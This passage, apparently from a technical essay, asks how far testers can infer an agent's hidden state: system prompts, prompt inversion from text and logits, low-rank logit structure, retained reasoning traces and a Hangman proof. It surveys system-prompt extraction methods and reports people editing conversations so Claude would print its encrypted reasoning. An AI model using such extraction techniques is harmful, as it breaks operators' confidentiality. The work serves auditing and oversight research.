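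The argument fails when there is a system prompt, because the software keeps the prompt in the window however long the conversation gets. Liu and colleagues represent the prompt as an extra slot that the shift doesn't affect. If the slot contains S, the window in the example is S A B C D at the start and S E F G H after four steps. The tester then knows every token except S, and running more steps won't push S out.

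The theorem therefore no longer guarantees that the tester can find the state, but they may still be able to. The hidden token still affects the scores, so it may affect the text. A system prompt's instruction to use formal English leaves some evidence in every reply, but most replies contain no evidence of a rule that invoices above £5,000 need a manager's approval. Whether a tester can identify the prompt depends on the model, the range of possible prompts and the questions, so the paper turns to experiments.

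Liu and colleagues also consider models that feed a list of numbers back into the window instead of a chosen token. These numbers needn't correspond to any word, so the tester can't copy the state from the transcript. They prove that for some φ and some form of feedback, the system is neither observable nor reconstructible. In the proof, the internal numbers stay within a bounded region where the visible output is always the same, so the output carries no information about the state.

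This existence proof shows that somebody could build such a model, but not that any model in use is one. A model that always outputs the same word would be useless, and the theorem doesn't establish how much a useful model could hide.

### How many prompts lead to the same text?

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2 (2019) and LLaMA-2-7B (2023), which both have public weights. In the simplest experiment, the system prompt was a single token, chosen from 100 possible tokens. For each system prompt, they gave the model the same sentence from a collection of film reviews as the user's message and let it write up to 100 tokens. They then looked for the largest set of system prompts that produced exactly the same text.

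The experiments also used hidden prompts from outside the vocabulary, each made by averaging the numerical codes of ten random tokens. In another version, the slot held a memory that the model overwrote at every step with a blend of its m highest-scoring tokens. The tester knew the slot's initial contents but not m, a whole number from 1 to 20.

| What was hidden | Largest indistinguishable set, GPT-2 | Largest indistinguishable set, LLaMA-2-7B |
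|---|---|---|
| A token from the vocabulary | 35% | 20% |
| A prompt outside the vocabulary | 70% | 15% |
| The setting of a one-step memory | 80% | 30% |

In the worst case in the first row, a tester who reads GPT-2's text can only narrow 100 possible prompts down to 35. That is about 1.5 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify the prompt. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so even one token could in principle distinguish 100 prompts, and the length of the output wasn't the obstacle.

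The prompts were harder to tell apart by text alone, because the text leaves out most of what the model computes. Liu and colleagues found that different system prompts almost always led to different token scores (logits), even when the text was the same. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. If one prompt gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and another gives it 0.55, a greedy model may answer "yes" under both, but a tester who can read the logits sees the difference immediately.

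The choice of question also made a large difference. In a test of GPT-2 with 1,000 possible system prompts, Liu and colleagues used optimisation to find a user message that best separated the prompts. This message cut the largest indistinguishable set to about 1% of the prompts, or ten, and did better than every message they had written by hand, including a direct request to print the first token. The large sets in the table are therefore partly due to weak questions, just as an input of zero reveals nothing about x when the output is ux.

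However, the optimised message was a list of numbers fed straight into the model, so nobody could type it into a chat window. Finding it also required the model's weights. The message also worked on prompts outside the vocabulary, but less well on the memory models. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better message could separate every prompt.

They also showed that a hidden prompt can leave the start of a reply unchanged but alter what comes later, so a short transcript may miss its effect.

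### How far these percentages apply to present agents

The percentages probably don't apply to present-day agents. The experiments compared replies to single messages, not to every permitted sequence of messages. Two prompts that produce the same reply to one film review may produce different replies to the next.

A tester who can send several messages should do better than the table suggests. The largest set, with 35 prompts, contains 595 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 12%. If a second message grouped the prompts independently of the first, only about 1.4% of pairs would fall into the largest set both times. The improvement will probably be smaller in practice, because a token that barely affects one reply probably barely affects the next.

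The system prompts were also unrealistic. Each was a single arbitrary token, which isn't an instruction and may have little effect on a reply about a film. Real system prompts can contain thousands of words and affect almost everything an agent writes, so they are easier to detect. But they are harder to identify completely, because there are vastly more possible prompts and some of their instructions apply only in rare situations.

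The memory results are the weakest evidence, because nobody had trained GPT-2 or LLaMA-2-7B to use such a memory. In one example, most settings of m were indistinguishable because GPT-2 was stuck in a loop, repeating "I am not sure if they can" for every setting from 3 to 19. An agent trained to use its memory might reveal much more or much less about it.

The argument about the window doesn't depend on any of these details. If the software keeps a prompt in place, visible text never pushes it out, whether the model is GPT-2 or a current one. The experiments also show that, in at least some models, the visible text doesn't compensate for the prompt remaining there.

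### Different prompts lead to different internal states

Information about a hidden prompt is almost certainly somewhere inside the model. At each token, a transformer computes a list of numbers, which is the technical meaning of "hidden state". It calculates the scores for its next token from the last of these lists. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for almost all transformers of the usual kind, any two different prompts that fit in the window lead to different final lists, so the function from prompts to internal states is injective.

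Developers usually start training from random weights. "Almost all" here means that if they draw these weights from a continuous distribution and train the model by ordinary gradient descent, the probability that any two prompts share a final list is zero. The proof requires the model's components to be smooth functions of a certain kind. Somebody can still build an exception on purpose, for example by giving two words in the vocabulary the same numerical code.

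Computers round numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in actual models. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they then took the ten prompts with the most similar final states and added every possible next token to each. They compared more than 343 billion pairs per model and again found no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) also found none at full precision or with the internal values rounded to 8 bits, but it found a small number when they were rounded to 4 bits.

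This doesn't contradict the experiments by Liu and colleagues, because their tester saw only text. Two system prompts can lead to different internal states and different token scores but the same highest-scoring token every time. A tester who can see the internal states can learn much more about the prompt. Using GPT-2 Small's weights and its internal state at every token, Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 of their test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds each on average, though these prompts were only 20 tokens long.

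Recovering a prompt from the final state alone should also be possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that injectivity means only one prompt is correct, but that a tester still has to compute it. Trying every 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 10⁹⁴ attempts.

Injectivity also raises a problem for the idea that different prompts can have the same meaning. Liu and colleagues point out that a tester may not need the exact prompt if they can find one with the same meaning. They define a text's meaning as the set of all texts that lead to the same scores, a form of Nerode equivalence, and assume that each set contains many texts. But if no two prompts lead to exactly the same scores, each set contains only one text, and adding a comma to a system prompt changes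 its meaning under this definition.

A more useful definition would count two prompts as equivalent if their output probabilities differ by less than some tolerance. But prompts then no longer fall neatly into classes, because prompts A and B may differ by less than the tolerance, and so may B and C, while A and C differ by more than it. The tester has to choose a tolerance based on what they want to predict.

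### Recovering a prompt from probabilities

Research on language model inversion tries to recover a hidden prompt from a model's outputs. Many of its best results depend on seeing the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed why these are so informative by replacing one word in a Wikipedia text with a synonym. Far from the changed word, the probabilities of the most likely next tokens could be almost the same as before, but small differences remained among the unlikely tokens, which rarely appear in the text a model generates.

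Morris and colleagues recovered 27% of hidden prompts exactly on Llama-2 7B, using the full list of probabilities for one next token, without access to the weights. On the chat version they recovered 23%, while a comparable method that used only a sample of text recovered none.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues raised the rate on the chat model from 23% to 51% by using probabilities from up to 64 successive tokens (*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, 2025). They exactly recovered 60% of prompts that asked for computer code, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. The tester doesn't need the model's weights, but does need the probabilities of several thousand tokens at every step. On some commercial services, users can work these out by adjusting a setting that makes chosen tokens more likely, though the provider can prevent this by removing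 the setting.

System prompts were much harder to recover. The method scored 89 out of 100 on a measure of shared words for ordinary instructions, but only 34 and 38 on two collections of system prompts. Nazir and colleagues think this is probably because developers train chat models not to reveal their system prompts. The models in these studies are also a few years old, and exact recovery was already less common with Llama 3 than with Llama 2.

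Access to the weights helps, but doesn't make recovery easy. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) used a model's weights and logits to recover natural text of up to 17 tokens, with no false matches. It also states that no existing method reliably recovers a model's input from its output text or logits alone.

### Recovering a prompt from text

A tester who sees only text may still be able to identify the prompt in theory, if the software draws tokens at random. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, prove that even answers to unrelated questions can do this. Suppose the true system prompt is s* and the tester considers another prompt, s. They measure how badly s predicts the answers by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each one. With unlimited answers, this average is:

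L(s) = H + D(s*, s)

H is the unavoidable uncertainty from random sampling, and D measures how much the answer probabilities under s differ from those under s*. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. The true prompt therefore has the lowest possible average, and under mild conditions on the model, no other prompt has an average that low.

Random replies can thus make a system prompt more observable. Greedy decoding hides a change in an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.55, but random sampling shows it as a difference in how often the answer appears. The theorem assumes that the software samples from all the model's probabilities without altering or filtering them, and a commercial agent's software may not do this. The theorem also puts no limit on the number of answers, and the tester needs very many if two prompts lead to nearly the same probabilities.

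Hu and colleagues tried to recover a system prompt from 10,000 answers and the model's weights. The prompt told the model to love a certain animal, and they then asked it only to continue lists of numbers. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered prompt named the right animal. The recovered prompts were worded differently from the original, but when the researchers used them as system prompts, the model named that animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 98% under the original prompt and 5% under the default one.

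Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) found an even wider gap between wording and meaning in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*. Their method uses the model's weights and eight replies, each to a different question. It recovered only two of 500 system prompts exactly (0.4%), but another language model gave the recovered prompts a score of 94.2 for similarity in meaning to the originals.

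Some methods ask the agent for its system prompt. *Just Ask* (2026) concludes, from tests with ordinary access to deployed models, that developers can't keep system prompts secret with current technology. But an agent's account of its prompt is only an output, so a tester who can't see the original has to check it in some other way.

The task is much easier when the tester only wants to know whether an agent is using a particular prompt. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, using only questions and text replies on four commercial model families. They compared the replies under an original prompt, a paraphrase of it, and an unrelated prompt from the same field. On average, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in the replies. It explained 43% for mathematics problems, because models work through them in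 different styles under different prompts, but less than 2% for general-knowledge questions with standard answers.

In about 88% of comparisons where both agents ran on the same model, the paraphrase was closer to the original than the unrelated prompt was. Across different models, the figure was about 73%. One question is weak evidence, but Chen and colleagues found that 25 questions, with three replies to each, were enough for reliable detection in most settings. If each question gives the right verdict 79% of the time, a majority vote over 25 independent questions is right more than 99.9% of the time. They acknowledge that questions on the same subject aren't fully independent, so the real accuracy may be lower.

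An irrelevant change to the prompt can also make the test fail. On a task with short answers, adding one sentence about formal tone before the copied prompt cut the rate from 98% to 55%, which is close to guessing. The added sentence changed the style of the replies but not the task.

### The exact prompt or one with the same effect

A tester who wants to predict an agent's behaviour doesn't need the exact wording of its system prompt. "Get a manager's approval for invoices above £5,000" and "Don't pay more than £5,000 without asking a manager" should lead to nearly the same actions. The 0.4% rate of exact recovery for system prompts therefore understates how useful the method is for this purpose. Exact wording matters for other purposes, such as proving that somebody copied a text.

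High scores for meaning can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a tester recovers all 40 instructions in a system prompt except the one about invoices. A judge who compares the two prompts will probably find them very similar. An assistant that uses the recovered prompt will behave correctly in almost every conversation, but it will pay a £6,000 invoice without asking anyone. Chen and colleagues call two prompts functionally equivalent if they lead to comparable behaviour on a task. These two could easily meet that definition if the task didn't include large invoices.

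The result by Hu and colleagues may have the same gap. They tested whether the recovered prompts reproduced one preference, which the original prompt had stated openly and repeatedly. This is close to the best case for recovery, because the preference affected the model's probabilities even when the model was writing numbers. An instruction that applies only to large invoices may change those probabilities so little that 10,000 answers on other topics don't reveal it.

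A tester can check a recovered prompt by giving it to their own copy of the model and comparing the copy's replies with the real agent's. The comparison should cover the kinds of requests whose replies they want to predict, including large invoices. If the replies agree, the recovered prompt is useful for those requests even if its wording is wrong. The check requires access to the same model and permission to send the requests. An operator who wants to know about the invoice rule can read the system prompt.

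## How compact a state predicts a language model's behaviour

If differently worded system prompts can have nearly the same effect, the text in a context window probably contains more than a tester needs to predict the model's behaviour, and a much shorter description might be enough. For a linear system, the rank of the Hankel matrix gives the length of the shortest sufficient description. A similar matrix exists for language models.

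### A table of histories and futures

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) calls this table the extended logit matrix. Each row represents a history, which is any text the model might already have in its context, and each column represents a future, which is any text that might come next, together with one token that might follow it. The entry is the model's score (logit) for that token after reading the history and then the future. With a chat model, a future can include the tester's next message as well as the model's reply.

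They shift the scores to average zero over the vocabulary. This doesn't affect the probabilities, because softmax computes them by exponentiating the scores and scaling the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a model has only two tokens, "yes" and "no", so that their shifted scores are always equal and opposite. Here are its scores for "yes" after three histories about a water pipe, each followed by one of three questions:

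| History | "Is it urgent?" | "Should I phone someone?" | "Can it wait until Monday?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe is dripping | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The pipe has burst | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| The pipe is leaking steadily | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The row for the steady leak is half the row for the drip plus half the row for the burst, so the table has rank 2. A tester who has the rows for the drip and the burst can work out these weights from the steady leak's scores on the first two questions. The steady leak's predicted score on the question about Monday is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, or a 50% chance of "yes".

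The weights apply to scores, not to probabilities. When asked about phoning someone, the model answers "yes" 50% of the time after the drip and 98% of the time after the burst. The average of these two probabilities is 74%, but the model actually answers "yes" 88% of the time after the steady leak.

Using scores instead of probabilities can make the state far smaller. For example, suppose a model writes 20 random bits and then repeats them. After the first 20 bits, each of the 1,048,576 possible histories determines a different continuation, so a table of probabilities has 1,048,576 independent rows. Golowich and colleagues show that with scores, a state of 21 numbers can approximate this behaviour as closely as desired. Twenty of the numbers store the bits, and the last is always 1.

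For futures of a single token, the rank is always low because a language model computes its scores from a list of a few thousand numbers in its last layer, and the rank can't exceed the length of that list. This limit doesn't apply to longer futures, where the rank could in principle grow exponentially with the length of the text. Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas (2026), in *ReFoRM Reading Group*, a set of slides from Stanford University, likewise note that a transformer's extended table need not have low rank in the worst case. Experiments are needed to determine whether it has low rank in practice.

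### What the measurements show

Golowich and colleagues measured five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, mostly from Wikipedia. The histories were 50–200 characters long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the full table would have had 10¹³ entries, so they kept only the 50 most likely tokens after each future. Keeping 200 tokens, or 50 random ones, gave similar results.

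They then approximated each table by tables of rank 5 to 500 and measured how far the approximate probabilities were from the model's own. The error followed a power law, so each doubling of the rank reduced it by about the same proportion. The curve hardly changed when they used tables with 2, 4, 8 or 16 times fewer entries. This stability is the main evidence that the pattern would continue in the complete table, which has exponentially many rows and nobody can compute.

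An untrained model showed no such structure. The error at a given rank fell sharply early in pre-training, then rose slowly towards its final value. The structure therefore doesn't come from the architecture alone, and may come partly from language itself. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) found that the frequencies of next tokens in real text also closely fit a low-rank table of scores. That result covers only single tokens, and might not hold for a larger sample of text.

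The number of state variables a tester needs depends on how much error they will accept, because the singular values here decline smoothly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the i-th singular value is roughly proportional to i^−0.536. In the Fibonacci example, the singular values dropped so steeply that two variables were clearly enough.

The exponent also affects how the rank needed grows with the size of the table. If the singular values fall faster than i^−0.5, a fixed rank is enough for any given accuracy, however large the table becomes. If they fall more slowly, the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table. The untrained model's exponent of 0.374 is well below this threshold, while 0.536 is only just above it. If that law continued indefinitely, halving the remaining error in the scores would take about 230 million times as many state variables, though errors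 in the probabilities may shrink faster. Golowich and colleagues also report that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the table grows, so there is little reason to be confident that a fixed rank is enough.

### Predicting a continuation from other histories

A short list of numbers is a state only if it also predicts futures that were not used to find it. To test this, Golowich and colleagues took 50 short Wikipedia passages and expressed each passage's row as a weighted sum of the rows of 40,000 other histories. They fitted the weights on 10,000 futures, then used the same weights to generate 15 more tokens of each passage. At each step, they appended the tokens generated so far to all 40,000 histories, combined the resulting scores using the weights, and sampled the next token.

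The combined scores predicted the model's probabilities better than an earlier checkpoint of it did, and better than the model did when it could see only the last five tokens. Given a passage that ended with "Krishna Bhatt has been twice the", the method continued with "recipient of the Award for literary Excellence".

They also tried fitting the weights on the next token alone. The resulting text usually got the first word or two right and then went wrong. For example, it said Krishna Bhatt had received a "Golden Mapuhal Trophy at the General Bob badi of". Two histories can lead to the same next token but to different text after it.

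### A network with one matrix for each token

If the table's rank is exactly d, a model with d state variables reproduces the language model's behaviour perfectly. The model is an input-switched affine network, a design that Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017 because its workings are easy to interpret. It repeats two steps:

z(t) is drawn from softmax(Bx(t−1))

x(t) = A_z(t) x(t−1)

The state x is a list of d numbers. The matrix B turns x into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the network draws a token z from the resulting probabilities. Each token has its own matrix A, and the network multiplies the state by the drawn token's matrix before drawing the next token. Each token in a tester's message changes the state in the same way. In Kalman's equations, by contrast, A is the same at every step, and the input only adds a term to the state.

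Suppose a program writes 1,000 random bits and then a final bit, which is 0 with 90% probability if the number of 1s in certain secret positions is even, and 1 with 90% probability if it is odd. Computer scientists call this a noisy parity. A network with two state variables can produce it. The state is (1, 0) when the count so far is even and (0, 1) when it is odd. A 1 in a secret position swaps the two numbers, and every other bit leaves them unchanged. B gives both bits equal scores until the last step, when it gives the higher score to 0 if the state is (1, 0) and to 1 if the state is (0, 1).

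In this example, the matrices have to change with the position in the text because a 1 matters only at some positions. Golowich and colleagues allow such changes in general. A network with fixed matrices can produce the same behaviour, but it may need T times as many state variables for texts of T tokens.

By their theorem, a model that writes texts of a fixed length is equivalent to one of these networks with d state variables if and only if the table has rank at most d wherever we divide the text into history and future. A network with d state variables must meet this condition because its later scores, after any history, are its current state multiplied by a series of matrices that depend only on the future. The table is therefore the product of a matrix of states, with d entries for each history, and a matrix determined by the futures, so its rank can't exceed d.

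To build the network from the table, we choose d histories of each length whose rows can express all the other rows for that length as weighted sums. The state is the list of weights that gives the current history's row, like the two halves in the pipe example. When a token arrives, its matrix converts these weights into weights on the rows chosen for the new length. Choosing different histories gives different coordinates for the same behaviour, as with Kalman's minimal realisations.

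### State as a set of predictions

Researchers described states by what they predict long before language models existed. In 1989 the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young grouped pasts into what are now called causal states. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give every future the same probability, which extends Nerode's equivalence to random systems. In 2001 Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed predictive state representations, in which the state is a list of probabilities for the results of tests that could be run next. In the linear version, the list needs only a few core tests, because the probability of any other result is a weighted sum of theirs. The logit matrix uses a similar method with scores. A linear description can be much smaller than a list of causal states. For example, the model that repeats 20 bits has a separate causal state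 for every possible 20-bit string.

### Learning the state from queries

Someone who sees only a model's output may be unable to learn even a two-variable state. The noisy parity example has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of secret positions. A few thousand samples contain enough information to identify the right set, but cryptographers assume that no method can find it in a reasonable time when the number of bits is large.

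A tester who can choose the history can easily find the secret positions by supplying strings of zeros with a single 1. The logits for the final bit show whether that 1 is in a secret position, so a thousand such queries reveal the whole set. Without the logits, sampling the final bit 31 times for each string would almost certainly be enough. In this example, choosing the history helps much more than seeing the logits.

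Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, prove that queries are enough in general, provided the table is close enough to low rank. Their algorithm may choose any text and read the logits for the next token. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the rank, the length of the texts, the size of the vocabulary and the inverse of the permitted error. In outline, it works like this:

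1. Draw sample texts from the model, and choose a set of basis histories from their openings.
2. Keep a list of test futures, and record each basis history's scores on them.
3. Draw a new text. At each point, find weights on the basis histories that agree with the text so far on the test futures.
4. Check whether these weights also predict the scores for the rest of the new text.
5. If they don't, add the continuation that exposed the error to the list of test futures, and start again.

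Each failure reveals a direction in the d-dimensional state that the test futures had barely covered. Each position has only about d such directions, up to logarithmic factors, so the process ends. The algorithm solves for the weights at all positions together because calculating them one token at a time could make them grow exponentially, along with any errors.

L* also adds a column when it receives a counterexample, but it relies on an oracle to supply one. This algorithm looks for counterexamples in random samples from the model, so its guarantee is weaker. The learned model gives texts nearly the right probabilities overall, but some individual predictions may be wrong.

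Golowich and colleagues tried a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The learned model, of rank 4,000, wrote readable but odd sentences, such as one about a baby bear who was upset but "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

### The gap between the theorem and real models

The theorem requires the average error of the best rank-d table to be below about d^−9.5. Golowich and colleagues measured this error on OLMo2-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of 1 to 20 tokens. It fell only as about d^−0.1. Ignoring constant factors, the two compare as follows:

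| State variables (d) | Error the theorem allows | Measured trend |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.63 |
| 500 | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.54 |

Adding state variables widens the gap, because the requirement tightens much faster than the error shrinks. At the measured slope, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many variables. Longer texts and larger vocabularies also tighten the requirement.

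A polynomial number of queries can also be very large. If the scores fit a table of rank 100 almost exactly, the proof's bound is about 10³⁴ queries for 20-token texts, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm may need far fewer in practice, as the results on children's stories suggest, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Golowich and colleagues ask whether a better algorithm could avoid the dependence on rank altogether. Mehrotra and colleagues mention parallel work that relaxes the theorem's conditions.

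The theorem shows that a compact state is learnable for an idealised class of models, but it doesn't yet apply to the models whose tables motivated it.

### From language models to agents

In all these experiments, the tester writes the entire history, so there is no hidden state and the method only compresses what the tester already knows. If an agent has an unseen note in its context, each row of the table describes a history with that note added. As with a fixed system prompt, the tester can't tell which part of the behaviour the note causes.

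The experiment with the Wikipedia passages suggests a way to study a hidden history. It fitted the weights to the passage's scores without using the passage's words, so the same calculation should work for a history that the tester can't read. The result would describe the hidden text's effect as a mixture of known histories. But the experiment used 10,000 futures, each added to the same passage, so a tester would have to fork the agent thousands of times and read its logits each time.

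Estimating the logits from sampled replies would take a very large number of samples, because the least likely tokens rarely appear. If shifted scores can range from −10 to 10, the bound from Golowich and colleagues is about 5 × 10¹⁵ samples per text to estimate every score to within 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Some services let users raise the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and a tenfold increase would cut the number to about 7 billion. Whether a different algorithm could learn efficiently from ordinary samples is an open problem.

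A tester without a copy of the agent's model might be able to use a different one, because models seem to share some of this linear structure. Golowich and colleagues found that many of the relationships between histories were the same in all the trained models they compared. Newer evidence comes from research on how training data can carry traits that no single example shows. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* explains this by the way prompts shift a model's scores. Hu and colleagues used a related method to filter pairs of preferred and rejected replies, keeping those for which a certain system prompt most increased the preferred reply's advantage in log-probability. Training on these pairs strengthened the prompt's trait in other models, including four unrelated to the one that scored them. The prompt's effect on scores must therefore have been partly the same across models. This does not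 yet show that weights fitted on one model would predict another's replies.

The experiments also used short texts, while an agent's context may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. In the proof about repeating bits, the state needs one number for each bit. An agent that can quote any line of a long file may likewise need a state that grows with the file, and we can't tell how fast it would grow from measurements on 200 characters of Wikipedia.

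Even a very accurate compact state can leave out the rule a tester cares about. Suppose a table has 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. Ten of the histories contain a note that invoices above £5,000 need approval, and ten of the futures contain such an invoice. The note matters in only 100 of the 100 million combinations. If the compact model ignored the note and had an error of 10 in each of those cases, the average error would rise by 0.00001. Because that increase is so small, the approximation would probably discard the note as noise.

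Exact low rank doesn't solve this problem. Golowich and colleagues point out that part of the rank may come from "very rare sequences that will be impossible for us to find", so their algorithm is guaranteed to cover only what is reasonably common. A tester could add more large invoices to the futures, or report the worst error as well as the average. Either change would expose the missing rule, but only if the table includes both the note and a large invoice.

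## Reasoning traces and private working memory

Besides the system prompt, which somebody else wrote, many agents have hidden text that they write themselves. The model produces a reasoning trace before each reply, and the user sees only the reply. Suppose the office assistant receives an invoice and notes in its trace that the supplier has changed its bank details, so it will pay this time but refuse the next invoice. The visible reply is "Paid". To predict what happens to the next invoice, a tester needs to know what the software does with that trace.

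### When a trace is part of the state

If the software discards the trace after the reply, the trace can affect later behaviour only through the reply and any changes the agent made to files, accounts or notes. Here it left only the word "Paid". The model will read the next invoice without its earlier suspicion, and may or may not become suspicious again. If the software keeps the trace in the context, the model will read its own decision and probably refuse to pay.

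Whether a trace counts as state also depends on the length of a step. If a step is one token, the trace is state, because every token of reasoning can affect the next. If a step is a whole turn, a discarded trace is part of that step's random term w, and two copies of the assistant with the same transcript but different discarded traces are in the same state. If the software keeps the traces, the copies may be distinguishable.

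If an agent discards its reasoning and has no hidden prompt or stored memory, the transcript is its complete state between turns, and the tester can read it. If the agent keeps its reasoning, part of its state is hidden. Waiting for old reasoning to leave the context window doesn't help, because each turn adds more. The hidden part can easily be longer than the visible part. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) gives an example in which 128 of the 148 tokens a model generated to tell a joke were reasoning.

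### Which systems keep their reasoning

In that 2025 guide, OpenAI's models kept their reasoning while they worked through a series of tool calls, then lost it when the user sent another message. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* described the same practice for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. The default has since changed. According to OpenAI's current documentation, GPT-5.6 models read their available reasoning from all earlier turns unless the developer chooses otherwise. Other companies have made similar changes:

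| Model | Reasoning during a series of tool calls | Reasoning after the next user message, by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Stays in context | Drops out |
| GPT-5.6 family | Stays in context | Stays in context |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and later versions; Fable and Mythos | Stays in context | Stays in context |
| Earlier Claude models | Stays in context | Drops out |
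| Gemini 3 | Stays in context | Stays if the server stores the conversation or the developer resends the reasoning |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models | Stays in context | Drops out |

The Claude rows come from Anthropic's *Thinking* and the last row from OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Google's *Gemini thinking* tells developers who manage the history themselves to resend every encrypted block of reasoning. Google's *Thought signatures*, which covers a different way of calling the models, says this is enforced only for tool calls in the current turn and recommended otherwise.

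A tester therefore can't always tell from a model's name whether its reasoning persists. According to *thinking mode*, a guide to the model GLM-4.7, the coding service keeps earlier reasoning by default, but the standard service doesn't. Willison (2025) quotes the developers of another model, M2, who often found that applications failed to send its earlier reasoning back. A tester with only a chat window may not know which of these cases applies.

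The middle column matters more for agents than for chatbots. Anthropic counts a whole series of tool calls as one turn, so an agent that works alone for hours on one instruction keeps its reasoning throughout, even if it runs on an older model. Passing the reasoning back between tool calls also improved results by about 3% in OpenAI's tests on SWE-bench.

Hidden reasoning can also be lost in the middle of a conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1, so switching from Fable to Opus drops it, but switching from Opus to Fable on Anthropic's own service keeps it. If a safety classifier moves a session to another model, the agent may lose a plan it made earlier, and the transcript may not show the loss.

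Providers have recently restricted what testers can do with retained reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on several recent models, the server now checks whether the system prompt, tools or messages before a block of reasoning have changed. If so, it rejects the request, or drops the block if the developer has asked for that. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI also removes reasoning when a developer edits what came before it. A tester can still fork such an agent, but can't change one earlier message and see how the agent would have behaved with the same reasoning.

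Anthropic made this change because outsiders were editing conversations to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, then using that reasoning to train rival models. The same method would have let a black-box tester read part of the hidden state. On some models, including Fable 5.2, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can use that reasoning. An outside investigator who receives a customer's full transcript therefore can't restart the agent from the state it was in.

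### Hangman without a secret word

In Hangman, the host chooses a secret word and shows a blank for each letter. The player guesses letters, and the host fills in the ones that occur in the word. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) ask in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* whether a language model can host the game if it remembers only the transcript.

They call such a model a public-only chat agent. If H(t−1) is the transcript so far and u(t) is the player's new message, the agent draws its reply from a distribution that depends on nothing else:

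y(t) ~ π( · | H(t−1), u(t))

The host in their task must choose a secret s and then give the reply that the rules require, R(s, H(t−1), u(t)). They define two properties. An agent has hidden-state consistency if all its replies are the ones the rules require for some fixed secret. It has public underdetermination if at least one other secret also fits the transcript until the rules of the game leave only one. Their theorem is that no public-only agent can guarantee both.

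Here is the proof for two words. Suppose the board shows six blanks, and the secret could be "planet" or "puzzle". When the player asks whether there is an "a", the host must say yes if the word is "planet" and no if it is "puzzle". A public-only agent reads the same transcript in both cases, so it says yes with the same probability p in both. It is right with probability p if the word is "planet" and 1 − p if the word is "puzzle", and these can't both be 1. An agent that answers at random, with p = 0.5, is wrong half the time in either case.

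The proof assumes that for any two secrets, some question requires different answers. This is true in Hangman, because two different words of the same length have different letters in at least one position. If the rules of a game required the same answers for two secrets whatever the questions, they would be indistinguishable states, and the host wouldn't need to remember which one it had chosen.

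### An agent that always chooses "planet"

The theorem is false as stated. An agent that plays every game as if the word were "planet" is a counterexample. Its replies depend only on the transcript, so it is public-only. Its replies are always right for one fixed word, so it has hidden-state consistency. The transcript fits several words until the player's guesses have ruled out every word but "planet", so the agent also has public underdetermination.

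The proof fails when it compares a case in which the secret is "planet" with one in which it is "puzzle", because the second case never occurs for this agent. A word can fit the transcript, and so seem possible to the player, even when there is no chance that the agent chose it.

The word can even differ from game to game. The agent could count the letters in the player's opening message and take the word at that position in a dictionary. The choice would look free to players who didn't know the rule, but the agent could work out the word again at every turn because the opening message stays in the transcript. Baldelli and colleagues note something similar in an appendix, that a model that always picks its most probable token would always produce the same secret for a given prompt.

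The argument does prove a slightly weaker theorem. Suppose that everything the agent reads leaves a positive chance that the secret is s and a positive chance that it is s′, and that some question requires different answers for the two. Then a public-only agent can't be guaranteed to answer it correctly. In other words, an agent that makes a random choice without showing it, and then sticks to it, must store something besides the transcript. This version of the theorem excludes the "planet" agent, and it is the one that matters for hidden state.

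Another kind of host never chooses a word. It can give any answer to a guess, as long as at least one word in the dictionary still fits all its answers. By the end, its answers all fit the final word, so nobody could tell from a single game that it hadn't chosen a word at the start. To find out, a tester has to return to the same point in the game more than once and ask different questions each time.

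### The fork test

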